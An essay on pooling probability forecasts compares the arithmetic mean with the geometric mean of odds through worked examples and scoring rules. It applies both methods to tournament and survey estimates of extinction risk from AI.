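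This is a good argument for pooling complete sets of probabilities, but not for pooling the odds on yes-or-no questions. If the experts answer only whether outcome 3 will happen, both say 49.98%, and the geometric mean of odds is also 49.98%. If they answer separately about each outcome, the pooled figures are about 2%, 2% and 50%, which add up to only 54%.

The arithmetic mean also fails to preserve independence. Suppose two experts think two events are independent. One gives each event a 10% chance, and therefore a 1% chance that both happen. The other gives each 50%, and therefore 25% for both. The arithmetic means are 30% for each event and 13% for both, but independent events with a 30% chance would both happen only 9% of the time. Geometric pooling over the four possible combinations gives 25% for each event and 6.25% for both, which keeps them independent. Under the mixture model,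 however, the arithmetic mean's 13% is correct, because if one event happens, the expert who gave the higher probabilities is more likely to be the one who is right.

Sevilla at first accepted Mennen's example as a point against averaging log odds, but later withdrew the concession, arguing that adding outcomes together is not a natural operation in Bayesian reasoning. This argument is of little help to anyone who needs to use the pooled figures for A, B and C together.

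### The link to scoring rules

Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden offer a justification for each average that assumes nothing about the forecasters' evidence. They look for the pooled forecast that guarantees the largest improvement in score over using the forecast of one expert picked at random, whatever the outcome. That forecast is the arithmetic mean of probabilities under the Brier score and the geometric mean of odds under the log score.

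In Neyman's example, one expert says 10% and another says 50%. The table shows the average penalty for repeating a random expert's forecast, and the penalties for reporting the arithmetic mean (30%) or the geometric mean of odds (25%).

| Forecast | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no | Log score if yes | Log score if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random expert's | 0.530 | 0.130 | 1.498 | 0.399 |
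| 30% | 0.490 | 0.090 | 1.204 | 0.357 |
| 25% | 0.563 | 0.063 | 1.386 | 0.288 |

Under the Brier score, 30% beats a random expert by 0.040 whether or not the event happens. A forecast of 35% also beats a random expert in both cases, but by less than 0.01 if the event doesn't happen. A forecast of 25% does worse than a random expert if the event happens. Under the log score, 25% beats a random expert by 0.111 in both cases, while 30% does so by only 0.042 if the event doesn't happen.

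The reason is how much a forecaster has riding on the outcome. Someone who reports a probability of p has a Brier penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. The difference is

p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1,

which rises in a straight line with the probability. Under the log score, the difference is

ln p − ln(1 − p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which is the log odds. To beat a random expert by the same amount in both cases, a forecaster must have as much riding on the outcome as the experts do on average. Under the Brier score that means averaging the probabilities, and under the log score it means averaging the log odds. A higher forecast would gain less if the event didn't happen, and a lower one would gain less if it did.

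On Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds did better on both scores, and Neyman doesn't conclude that people should choose the average that matches their scoring rule. Neyman instead advises asking how much the difference between very small probabilities matters. People who regard 1% and 0.01% as very different have a reason to use the log score and the geometric mean of odds, because both respond strongly to that difference.

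The guarantee is modest because a randomly chosen expert may be a poor standard of comparison. If two experts with separate evidence both say 25%, both averages are also 25%, even if their combined evidence supports 10%.

### Noise and news

Commenters on Mennen's post proposed two situations in which averaging log odds should work well. In one, each forecaster's log odds are the correct value plus a random error that follows a bell curve. That could happen if all the forecasters had the real evidence but each also accepted some false evidence, equally likely to point either way.

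Mennen objected that the rule isn't exactly right even here. With only one forecaster, it would return that person's answer unchanged, when the answer should be adjusted for the expected error. The commenter accepted this but pointed out that the average of the log odds approaches the truth as more forecasters are added, while the arithmetic mean doesn't.

If the true probability is 1% and forecasters typically err by a factor of ten in the odds, the arithmetic mean of a large crowd's probabilities will be near 6%. But if one unknown member of the crowd is right, as the mixture model assumes, 6% is the correct answer.

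The other situation is the earlier simulation, in which forecasters follow the same stream of news but stop at different dates. The geometric mean's lead over the arithmetic mean grew as the simulated news became more volatile.

A simpler version with three days shows why the more extreme forecast deserves extra weight. On Monday, the probability of an event is 50%. Tuesday's news moves it to 10% or 90%, with equal probability. If it falls to 10%, Wednesday's news moves it to 1% or back to 50%. Each forecaster checks the news on one random day. One says 50% and another says 10%.

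The 10% forecast must come from Tuesday. The more up-to-date figure is 10% if the 50% forecast comes from Monday, and 50% if it comes from Wednesday. For Tuesday's 10% to be calibrated, a return to 50% must be only about 18% likely, which makes Monday more than five times as likely as Wednesday. So the right answer is 16%, which is closer to the geometric mean of odds (25%) than to the arithmetic mean (30%).

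The commenter who built the simulation considered theoretical models, including their own, weak evidence at best. They agreed that people have to test the averages in each setting where they want to use them.

### Separate models or all-considered judgements

Sevilla's rule of thumb is to use the arithmetic mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and the geometric mean of odds for experts' all-considered judgements. For example, someone might make one estimate of when AI will transform society by assuming that it will develop from methods like those behind today's language models, and another by assuming that it will come from computer emulations of brains. At most one of those assumptions is right, so the mixture model fits. An expert's all-considered judgement, by contrast, should already allow for their preferred assumptions being wrong.

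One commenter replied that the distinction isn't sharp, because models can overlap, with assumptions that are only partly exclusive, and a person's judgement is itself the output of a kind of model. Sevilla tentatively answered that the important question may be how much the forecasters rely on different information. But that doesn't clearly favour the geometric mean, because both averages usually fail when forecasters have separate and accurate evidence.

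The two categories can also describe the same people. Two experts may have read all of each other's arguments and still say 10% and 0.1% because they disagree about one basic assumption. The rule gives 1.0% if we treat their forecasts as all-considered judgements, and 5.1% if we treat them as models with incompatible assumptions.

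## Which average should guide a decision about a small probability?

If the stakes are high and we can't tell which forecaster is right, the arithmetic mean is usually the safer guide, because expected losses are proportional to the probability and one expert's confidence is rarely a good enough reason to ignore another's warning. The geometric mean of odds does better when the lowest forecasts come from people who know more, or when the highest one is a mistake. The debate over which average to use is mostly about how often these two cases occur.

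### The insider

Sevilla's case for the geometric mean starts with an example in which an outsider who knows little about a subject gives an event a 10% chance, and an insider with privileged information gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.04%. If the insider says 1 in 10,000 instead, the arithmetic mean stays at about 5.0%, but the geometric mean falls to 0.33%. Sevilla thinks a pooled forecast should respond to how strong the insider's evidence is, and the arithmetic mean hardly does.

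Mennen replied that the example tacitly assumes the insider is better informed, and that if we know this, we should give the insider more weight whichever average we use. With 90% of the weight on the insider, the arithmetic mean is 1.09%, close to Sevilla's figure. It still barely changes when the insider's estimate drops from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, but that is correct if the outsider has a 10% chance of being right.

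Sevilla thought the example also worked with two equally knowledgeable experts, because an extreme forecast contains information that we shouldn't throw away. But the more extreme number doesn't always come from the person with more information. In *Average probabilities, not log odds*, Mennen imagines two experts who predict the next 20 flips of a coin. One gives every possible sequence the same chance, about 1 in a million. The other gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The expert who says 10% claims to know something remarkable about the coin, while the other gives the tiny probability that anyone would give for an ordinary coin.

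### Ord's prize

Toby Ord argues against the geometric mean using a choice between a sure gain of 10 and a gamble that pays 500 or nothing. One expert thinks the gamble has a 10% chance of paying, and another thinks 0.1%. If we take the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, the gamble's expected value is about 25 and we should take it, but if we take the geometric mean of their odds, its expected value is about 5 and we should take the sure 10.

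Suppose the pessimist says 1 in a billion instead of 0.1%. With the arithmetic mean, the gamble is still worth 25. The geometric mean drops to about 0.001%, so the gamble isn't worth taking even if the prize grows a thousandfold to 500,000. If the pessimist says zero, the geometric mean is also zero, and no prize is large enough. Ord thinks this is crazy. If the prize is 500,000 and one of two experts says 10%, he thinks we should take the gamble however low the other expert's estimate is.

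To see what the two sides disagree about, we can treat each pooled figure as a judgment about how likely each forecaster is to be right. The geometric mean of 1.04% corresponds to giving the optimist a 9.5% chance of being right and the pessimist the rest. When the pessimist says 1 in a billion, the optimist's implied chance falls to about 1 in 9,500. The gamble for 500,000 is worth more than 10 as long as the optimist has at least a 1 in 5,000 chance of being right. So anyone who follows the geometric mean and turns down the gamble must believe that the pessimist's confidence makes it almost certain that the optimist is wrong.

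Sometimes it should, but the pessimist's number has no other way to matter much. If the pessimist is right, the gamble for 500 is worth 0.5 at a chance of 0.1% and practically nothing at 1 in a billion, so we should take the sure 10 either way. Mennen similarly argues that if an event is important enough for such differences to matter, the possibility that the higher forecast is right matters far more.

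Sevilla suggested that the choice of average probably matters little in cost-benefit analysis, because the pooled probability doesn't change much, and matters more when the pooled probability is a starting point to be updated with later evidence. That is reasonable for the nuclear war estimates, but not for rare events in general. In Ord's example, the choice of average changes the expected value fivefold.

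A commenter, Linch, gave a more everyday version. Three equally trusted sources estimate the chance that a particular threat will shut down an organisation within ten years at 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%. The arithmetic mean is 3.4% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.1%. A risk of 0.1% is well below the usual rate at which organisations close, so a manager who relied on it might not investigate further. Linch thought that was too cavalier when one of the three sources gives 10%.

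### Would good forecasters ever disagree this much?

Ord also described two surveyors who estimate the chance that a holiday rental will collapse on any given night. One says 50% and the other says 0.00000000001%. Ord says you shouldn't sleep there, even though the geometric mean of odds is only about 0.00003%.

The forecasting researcher Nuño Sempere objected that competent forecasters would almost never disagree like this. When they do, either one of them has special information, like someone who has already seen how a coin landed, or something has gone very wrong. If the surveyor with the tiny probability were willing to bet heavily at those odds, Sempere would give that forecast a lot of weight and consider the geometric mean appropriate. Sempere accepted that the arithmetic mean might be more robust with randomly chosen experts, who can be catastrophically wrong.

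Burdzy and Pitman (2019), in *Bounds on the probability of radically different opinions*, give limits on how often two experts can disagree sharply if they start from the same beliefs, see different evidence and draw the right conclusions from it. Such experts can be 90 or more percentage points apart at most 18% of the time, and 99 or more points apart at most 2% of the time. But they can be 50 points apart every time, as with Sempere's coin, where one expert says 50% and the other has seen the coin and says 0% or 100%.

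These limits are in percentage points, so they barely constrain forecasts of rare events. Forecasts of 10% and 1 in a million are only ten points apart. Suppose an event happens in 10% of cases. One expert knows only this rate and always forecasts 10%. Another can almost always tell whether the event will happen, and so gives a probability near zero about nine times in ten. Both experts are calibrated, but their forecasts differ by a huge factor in most cases.

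So wide disagreement alone doesn't show that anyone has made a mistake. Sempere's argument works better as advice about whom to believe. When a calibrated forecaster says 1 in a million, someone who knows everything that forecaster knows, and more, can correctly say 10% or higher in at most one in 100,000 cases. If one of two calibrated forecasters knows everything the other does, a very low forecast next to a 10% one nearly always comes from the better-informed person. In that case, the low forecast is right. The geometric mean of 10% and 1 in a million is 0.03%, which is much too high but far closer than the arithmetic mean of 5%.

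Ord accepted that tiny probabilities would deserve this respect if experts were calibrated and allowed for all the ways their models could fail. In practice, he said, scientists often build a model that gives 10⁻¹² and report that as the probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), for example, reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The chance of an error in the reasoning behind such a number is much greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

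Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for that. A report can only give the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. The overall probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. We think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so the result would be about the same if the reported figure were 10⁻¹² or 10⁻⁴⁰.

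A 1 in 1,000 chance that an argument is flawed is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get the dose wrong for about 1% to 2% of the drugs they give. But a second, independent argument for the same conclusion makes error much less likely, because both arguments would have to fail.

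This correction hardly affects the arithmetic mean. When a report of 10⁻⁴⁰ is pooled with a forecast of 10%, the arithmetic mean is 5% both before and after the correction, while the geometric mean of odds rises from about 3 × 10⁻²¹ to 0.03%. Anyone who uses the geometric mean therefore has to ask whether each tiny probability is somebody's considered judgement or just the output of a model. To avoid this problem, Sempere suggested interviewing the scientists, giving the transcripts to skilled forecasters, and pooling the forecasters' probabilities instead.

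Another commenter pointed out that neither surveyor's figure is believable for a building that people rent out. It makes more sense to ignore both and look up how often such buildings collapse.

### Outliers at both ends

The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness. In the earlier lottery example, a ticket for a $1 million prize is worth about one cent. If nine forecasters give the correct probability and one carelessly says 1 in 10, the ticket's estimated value is about five cents using the geometric mean of odds and about $10,000 using the arithmetic mean.

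Mennen sees an advantage in the arithmetic mean because no single source can move it very far, since probabilities are limited to between 0 and 1 while log odds have no limits. That is true in percentage points, but one source can still multiply a small mean many times over, as the careless lottery player did by a factor of a million.

The table shows how one outlier affects the average of ten forecasts when the other nine are 1%. The trimmed mean here leaves out the highest and lowest forecasts. Clipping raises any forecast below a floor, here 1 in a million, to that floor.

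| Tenth forecast | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Geometric mean, clipped | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 90% | 9.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1% | 1% |

The median and the trimmed mean ignore an outlier whether it is high or low. One commenter recommended a trimmed median for cases like the lottery, where we have good reason to think that a few people are completely wrong. But in the virus example, the one person who said 1 in 10 had looked up the answer, so trimming discards the only forecast worth using. The numbers are the same in both cases, so no trimming rule can get both right.

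The median is also a poor summary of a group split between two schools of thought, though it protects against a few strange answers. If two experts say 10% and three say 0.001%, the median is 0.001%. If one of the three switches to 10%, the median rises to 10%, ten thousand times higher. The same switch raises the arithmetic mean only from 4% to 6%, and the geometric mean of odds from 0.04% to 0.27%.

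Clipping is a milder remedy that only helps with very low answers. The choice of floor is usually arbitrary, but the calculation by Ord and colleagues gives a reason for one. If we can't reduce the chance of an error in an argument below some level, we shouldn't accept a probability lower than that chance implies. The floor would then depend on the quality of the argument and be lower for a risk that several independent lines of evidence rule out.

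Sevilla advises removing badly calibrated outliers if we can identify them and then taking the geometric mean, or using something like the median if we can't. But Sevilla doesn't apply the geometric mean to everything. A commenter had estimated the risk of human extinction by fitting several statistical distributions to the same data. The results differed by many orders of magnitude, and the commenter used the median. Sevilla thought the arithmetic mean was more appropriate because the spread showed that most of the uncertainty came from a possible "fat tail", meaning that extreme events are much more common than the other models imply, and the priority was to rule that out. Sevilla would have reported both figures, but the commenter kept the median.

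### How earthquake engineers handled it

Engineers who design nuclear power plants have had to make this choice with money at stake. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the power industry, each asked experts about the earthquake risk at plants in the eastern United States. According to a panel of the US National Research Council, the two organisations ranked the sites in roughly the same order, but Livermore's estimates of the yearly chance of strong shaking were consistently higher, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

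The two studies' means often differed by more than their medians did, because Livermore's results were higher and covered a wider range.

*Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026) describes a compromise that the engineer Allin Cornell proposed in 1992. When the spread of a study's estimates isn't trustworthy, the analyst multiplies the study's median by the ratio of mean to median found in better studies. For example, if a study's median is 1 in 10,000 a year and the mean in good studies is typically three times the median, the corrected mean is 3 in 10,000 a year. This keeps the extra weight that an arithmetic mean gives to high estimates, but doesn't let one study's most extreme estimates determine how much. Forecasters of unprecedented events would struggle to use this method because they have no better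 studies to take the ratio from.

Researchers at Livermore later traced the disagreement to how the experts had been questioned. Once they accounted for this, the gap between the two studies' means shrank from orders of magnitude to small factors, a larger reduction than a different average could have achieved.

Engineers still use the mean. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas say that designers allow for uncertainty by using, for example, the mean or the 84th percentile, the value that 84% of the estimates fall below. *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* argues that if a decision has to rest on a single figure, the mean is always preferable to any percentile, including the median, because it fits with safety goals and cost-benefit analysis. This is essentially Ord's argument, applied to the design of real structures. The argument assumes that the range of estimates reflects real uncertainty, which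 Livermore's original range apparently didn't.

### The failing institution

Ord also gave an example where the arithmetic mean seems to go wrong. Two experts put the yearly chance that an institution will fail at 10% and 0.1%, and we want to know how long it will last. The arithmetic mean is 5.05% a year, which implies an average lifespan of about 20 years. The geometric mean implies about 100 years, which Ord found more reasonable. Ord thought it better still to work out the lifespan under each forecast, 10 years and 1,000 years, and average those. That gives 505 years, which corresponds to a yearly risk of 0.198%.

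So the same two forecasts seem to imply a yearly risk of either 5% or 0.2%, depending on the question. Another commenter explained that the answers differ because turning 5.05% into a lifespan of 20 years assumes that the risk stays at 5.05% for ever. But if we don't know which expert is right, every year the institution survives is evidence for the one who said 0.1%, and our estimate of the risk should fall.

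Suppose each expert starts with an even chance of being right. After n years of survival, Bayes' rule gives the expert who said 10% a probability of

0.9ⁿ / (0.9ⁿ + 0.999ⁿ).

| Years survived | Chance that the 10% expert is right | Risk of failure in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.05% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.15% |

The arithmetic mean gives the right risk for the first year, and 505 years is the right average lifespan. These figures don't conflict, because the average lifespan includes a 50% chance that the institution is one that typically lasts a thousand years. That average is misleading, though, because the institution is more likely than not to have failed by year 33. Someone deciding whether to deposit money there for a year should use 5%, and someone planning for the next century should use the whole table.

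Sevilla called this a good account of the example. It answers the apparent objection to the arithmetic mean, but it also shows that a single pooled number can be too little information for a decision about a repeated risk.

### One number or the whole spread?

Ord took the example to suggest that the right way to pool estimates depends on what the result will be used for. Any single average loses information. An ideal method would keep all the estimates, perhaps adjust them based on how experts form their judgements, and use them all to calculate expected value.

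Sevilla disagreed. In Sevilla's view, the forecasts are evidence about the event, and the ideal pooled figure is the probability of the event given that evidence. Once we have it, we should use it for every decision. Treating the probability as higher to be on the safe side needs a separate justification.

Another commenter worked out how the right average could depend on its purpose, if one of the experts is right and we don't know which. If what we care about is proportional to the probability, we need the arithmetic mean. If it is proportional to one divided by the probability, as an average lifespan is, we need the harmonic mean, which gives the 0.198%. The geometric mean of the probabilities fits only if what we care about depends on the logarithm of the probability, which isn't true of deaths or financial losses.

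A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* proposed a similar rule of thumb, averaging probabilities for bets and log odds for forecasts that will be scored. Mennen correctly replied that a proper scoring rule rewards people for reporting the same probability they would bet at.

Sevilla is right that a single probability is enough for a one-off decision that depends only on whether an event happens. The spread of the forecasts matters when we could find out more before deciding. In Linch's example, suppose a shutdown would cost 1,000 and the organisation can remove the threat for 10. The arithmetic mean of 3.4% implies an expected loss of 34, so it should pay the 10. But if it could first find out which source is right, it would pay only if the answer was 10%. That would cut its expected cost from 10 to about 3.7, so it should be willing to spend up to 6.3 to find out. If all three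 sources had said 3.4%, there would be no disagreement to investigate. The geometric mean of 0.1% implies an expected loss of only 1, so a manager who saw only that figure would neither pay nor investigate.

Sevilla accepts that the spread matters for deciding whether to gather information, so the two positions are closer than they appear. Sevilla also suggested that a wide spread makes the forecasts weaker evidence, but a commenter gave a counterexample. Suppose the question is whether a government will adopt an unusual policy, and a senior official says 90% while everyone else says 1%. If they are all reasonably calibrated and have good reason to be honest, these forecasts should raise our estimate much more than if everyone had said 10%. Sevilla conceded that "weaker evidence" wasn't quite the right description.

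## How far does the choice move tournament and survey estimates of AI extinction?

In the largest forecasting tournament on existential risk, the arithmetic mean of participants' estimates of the yearly risk of extinction from AI is 22 times the geometric mean of odds. For the risk by 2100, the ratio is between about 8 and 20. AI researchers give higher estimates in surveys, and the arithmetic mean of those estimates is usually two or three times the median.

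### The tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They debated 59 questions about nuclear war, pandemics, AI and other long-run threats.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate and revision. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for accurate predictions of what other participants would say.

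The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds despite all the discussion.

The median resists outliers, which was useful here because some of the answers were careless. One participant recalled people who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050. On the tournament's short-run questions, the median was also about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This result doesn't show whether the median was more accurate than either mean.

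The median's resistance to outliers can also hide very high answers. For AI extinction by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 1 in a million. If one of the 80 had said 1%, their arithmetic mean would have been at least 0.0125%, or 125 times the median.

### Three averages of the same forecasts

Vasco Grilo reanalysed the tournament's extinction forecasts, with superforecasters and experts in one pool. Grilo first turned each forecast into a constant yearly risk over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100. Someone who gives a total probability of p implies a yearly risk of

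1 − (1 − p)^(1/78),

so 1% by 2100 becomes 0.0129% a year. The table shows the averages of these yearly risks, without the answers of exactly zero.

| Cause of extinction | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Highest average / lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.120% | 0.0129% | 0.0055% | 22 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.021% | 0.0013% | 0.0009% | 22 |
| Natural causes other than disease | 0.0084% | 0.00006% | 0.00005% | 179 |
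| Any cause | 0.165% | 0.0287% | 0.0136% | 12 |

All three averages rank the causes in the same order, but the ratios between them differ. The estimate for AI is 14 times the estimate for natural causes by the arithmetic mean and about 117 times by the geometric mean. It is 73% of the estimate for all causes by the arithmetic mean and 40% by the geometric mean. A funder who divided a budget in proportion to risk would therefore divide it differently under each average.

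The middle 90% of the AI forecasts ranged from about 1 in a million to 37% for the cumulative probability through 2100. On the yearly scale, the 95th percentile was 46 times the median, but the median was about 11,000 times the 5th percentile. The very low forecasts pulled the geometric mean to less than half the median.

The 100% limit keeps the high answers from spreading as far as the low ones. If the answers were log-normally distributed with the same overall spread, the arithmetic mean would be nearly 3,000 times the geometric mean, rather than the actual 22 times.

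The arithmetic mean depends heavily on a few people. The highest forecast was 3.19% a year, or 92% by 2100. Without that forecast, the arithmetic mean would fall by about a sixth, from 0.120% to 0.100%, while the geometric mean would fall by only 4%.

### From yearly risk to risk by 2100

Over 78 years, the three AI averages compound to 8.9%, 1.0% and 0.43%. The 8.9% is higher than the arithmetic mean of people's forecasts for 2100, because averaging yearly rates gives extra weight to the most pessimistic forecasters.

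Suppose one person says 92% by 2100 and another says 1%. The arithmetic mean of their forecasts is 46.5%. Over 78 years, the forecasts imply yearly risks of 3.19% and 0.0129%, which average 1.60% and compound to 72% by 2100 at that average rate. The mistake is to hold the average risk constant, as in Ord's example of the failing institution.

Grilo's yearly figures still put the arithmetic mean of the 2100 forecasts between about 3.5% and 8.9%. The upper limit comes from averaging the yearly rates first and then converting that average to a total for 2100, which always gives a result at least as high as averaging the totals. The lower limit comes from the highest forecaster, whose total of 92% is about 29 times the yearly rate of 3.19%. The multiple is at least that large for everyone else, and close to 78 for small risks, so the mean of the totals must be at least 29 times the mean yearly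 rate of 0.120%.

The geometric mean is nearly the same whether the forecasts are pooled before or after yearly risks are converted to totals, because most of the forecasts are so small that the total is about 78 times the yearly risk. Pooling the odds of the totals directly gives about 0.45%. The arithmetic mean of the 2100 forecasts is therefore about 8 to 20 times the geometric mean of odds. The 22-fold gap applies to yearly risks, not to these totals.

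### Seven answers of exactly zero

Seven of the 163 forecasts of AI extinction were exactly zero, and six of those came from superforecasters. Including any of them would make the geometric mean of odds zero. Grilo left them out as unreasonable, since nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, but supposed that these forecasters meant an astronomically low risk. If they did, leaving them out removes the seven lowest estimates in the sample.

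The alternative is to replace each zero with a tiny number, and the result depends on which one.

| Yearly risk used for the seven zeros | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (left out) | 0.120% | 0.0055% | 22 |
| 1 in a million | 0.115% | 0.0046% | 25 |
| 10⁻¹³ | 0.115% | 0.0023% | 50 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.115% | 0.0012% | 99 |
| 0 | 0.115% | 0% | No limit |

The third row most plausibly shows what these people meant, because the lowest forecast above zero was about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ a year, or 1 in 100 billion by 2100. With that replacement, the answers of 4% of the participants lower the geometric mean by 58%. They lower the arithmetic mean by 4%, as they would with any tiny replacement, and move the median down only three or four places in the list of answers.

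I doubt that anyone can tell by reflection whether they believe 10⁻¹³ or 10⁻²⁰, yet the difference halves the geometric mean again.

The usual fixes for forecasts of 0% come from ordinary questions and don't suit this one. When Satopää and colleagues pooled superforecasters' answers on geopolitics, they counted 0% as 0.1%. For AI extinction by 2100, that would give someone who answered zero a probability a thousand times higher than someone who answered 1 in a million. Raising every forecast below 0.1% to that level would fix the reversed order, but it would also override everyone who deliberately gave a smaller number.

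### Pooling the group medians hides the disagreement

Averaging only the two published medians, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts, understates how much the choice of rule matters. The arithmetic mean is 1.7% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.1%. These are close because the medians leave out the spread within each group. The medians differ by a factor of eight, while individual forecasts differed by factors of hundreds of thousands.

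The same thing happens even with groups chosen because they disagree. In a follow-up project in 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Participants estimated the probability that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. The arithmetic mean of the medians is 16.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 6.4%, a ratio of only 2.6.

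### The wording of the question

The institute also asked members of the public about existential risk from AI, and the wording mattered far more than any pooling rule. The median answer was 5% with one version of the question and 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, with another. The low answers came from people who had seen example odds of improbable events, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

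Readers of the tournament announcement disagreed about the cause. One thought asking for a percentage pulls people towards numbers between 1 and 99, and that 0.1% feels like a low risk while 1 in 1,000 feels like a high one. Another thought the examples of rare events were the main cause, and proposed an experiment to separate the two effects.

An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The first reader agreed but pointed out that an effect a thousand times smaller than the one on the public could still change the estimates enormously.

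Question wording that produces tiny answers also distorts the geometric mean of odds more than the arithmetic mean of probabilities. If everyone in a crowd says 5%, and different wording then leads half of them to say 1 in 15 million, the arithmetic mean falls to 2.5%, while the geometric mean falls to 0.006%, more than 800 times lower than the original 5%.

The way a question is asked can also affect the high answers. The tournament's background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them 5%. One participant, who put the probability of AI extinction at 22%, suspected that others had taken a published estimate of 10% as the extreme view and been reluctant to go above it. If so, the arithmetic mean was lower than it would have been without the list.

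### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, about 15% of those contacted. Some respondents answered one of three questions about the chance that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Cause in the question | Answers | Arithmetic mean | Median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 3.2 |
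| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 1.9 |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 2.9 |

Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause such a disaster, so the second row should not be higher than the first. Yet its arithmetic mean is a fifth higher, while its median is twice as high. The median probably jumps straight from 5% to 10% because people tend to answer in round numbers.

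A more general question asked researchers to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. For extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, the median was again 5%, but the arithmetic mean was only 9%. The mean had fallen from 14% in 2022, while the median had not changed. Whether AI researchers had become less worried therefore depends on whether one uses the mean or the median.

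The published summaries don't give enough information to calculate the geometric mean of odds. On the first question, the quartiles (the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranked list) were 19 percentage points apart. They could be 1% and 20%, and then the geometric mean might be close to the median of 5%. But they could also be 0% and 19%, which would mean that at least a quarter of the researchers answered zero, and the geometric mean would depend mainly on the value used to replace those zeros.

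The averages are closer together in groups that are more worried. A February 2026 survey of 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security found a median of 25% and an arithmetic mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the researchers' first question for an audience at Harvard University. Before the event, the audience's mean was 50.5% and its median fell in the 40–60% range. When the typical answer is 50%, no answer can be more than twice as high, so a few very worried people can't pull the mean far above the median.

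### The expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make monthly forecasts about AI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the panel's May and June 2026 forecasts of a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years. This event is much broader than extinction, so the figures are not comparable with the tournament's 3%.

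The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. These are medians, so we can't tell from them how far apart the two means of the experts' forecasts would be. Combining the two scenarios into a single probability requires the arithmetic mean, weighted by how likely each scenario is, because the scenarios exclude each other. If these were the only two possibilities and were equally likely, a forecaster who gave the median answers should say 6%, not the 4.5% given by the geometric mean of odds.

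### Averaging historical comparisons

The largest gaps come from an exercise that pools historical frequencies instead of people's opinions. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) looked for classes of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble, such as the emergence of an unusually intelligent species, known extinction threats like asteroids, earlier inventions that seemed dangerous, and defective products. Freitas-Groff weighted the classes by judgement and pooled their frequencies with both means.

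| Quantity, over 50 years | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, all classes | 3.75% | 0.032% | 116 |
| Extinction, intelligent species only | 6.69% | 0.524% | 13 |
| Share of resources taken over, intelligent species only | 5.99% | 0.0141% | 425 |

The most striking pair, 5.99% and 0.0141%, are estimates of the share of other species' resources that a newly intelligent species takes, not of the risk of extinction. For extinction, the document's opening summary gives a mean of "~0.03%-4%", and the two ends of that range come from the two averaging rules.

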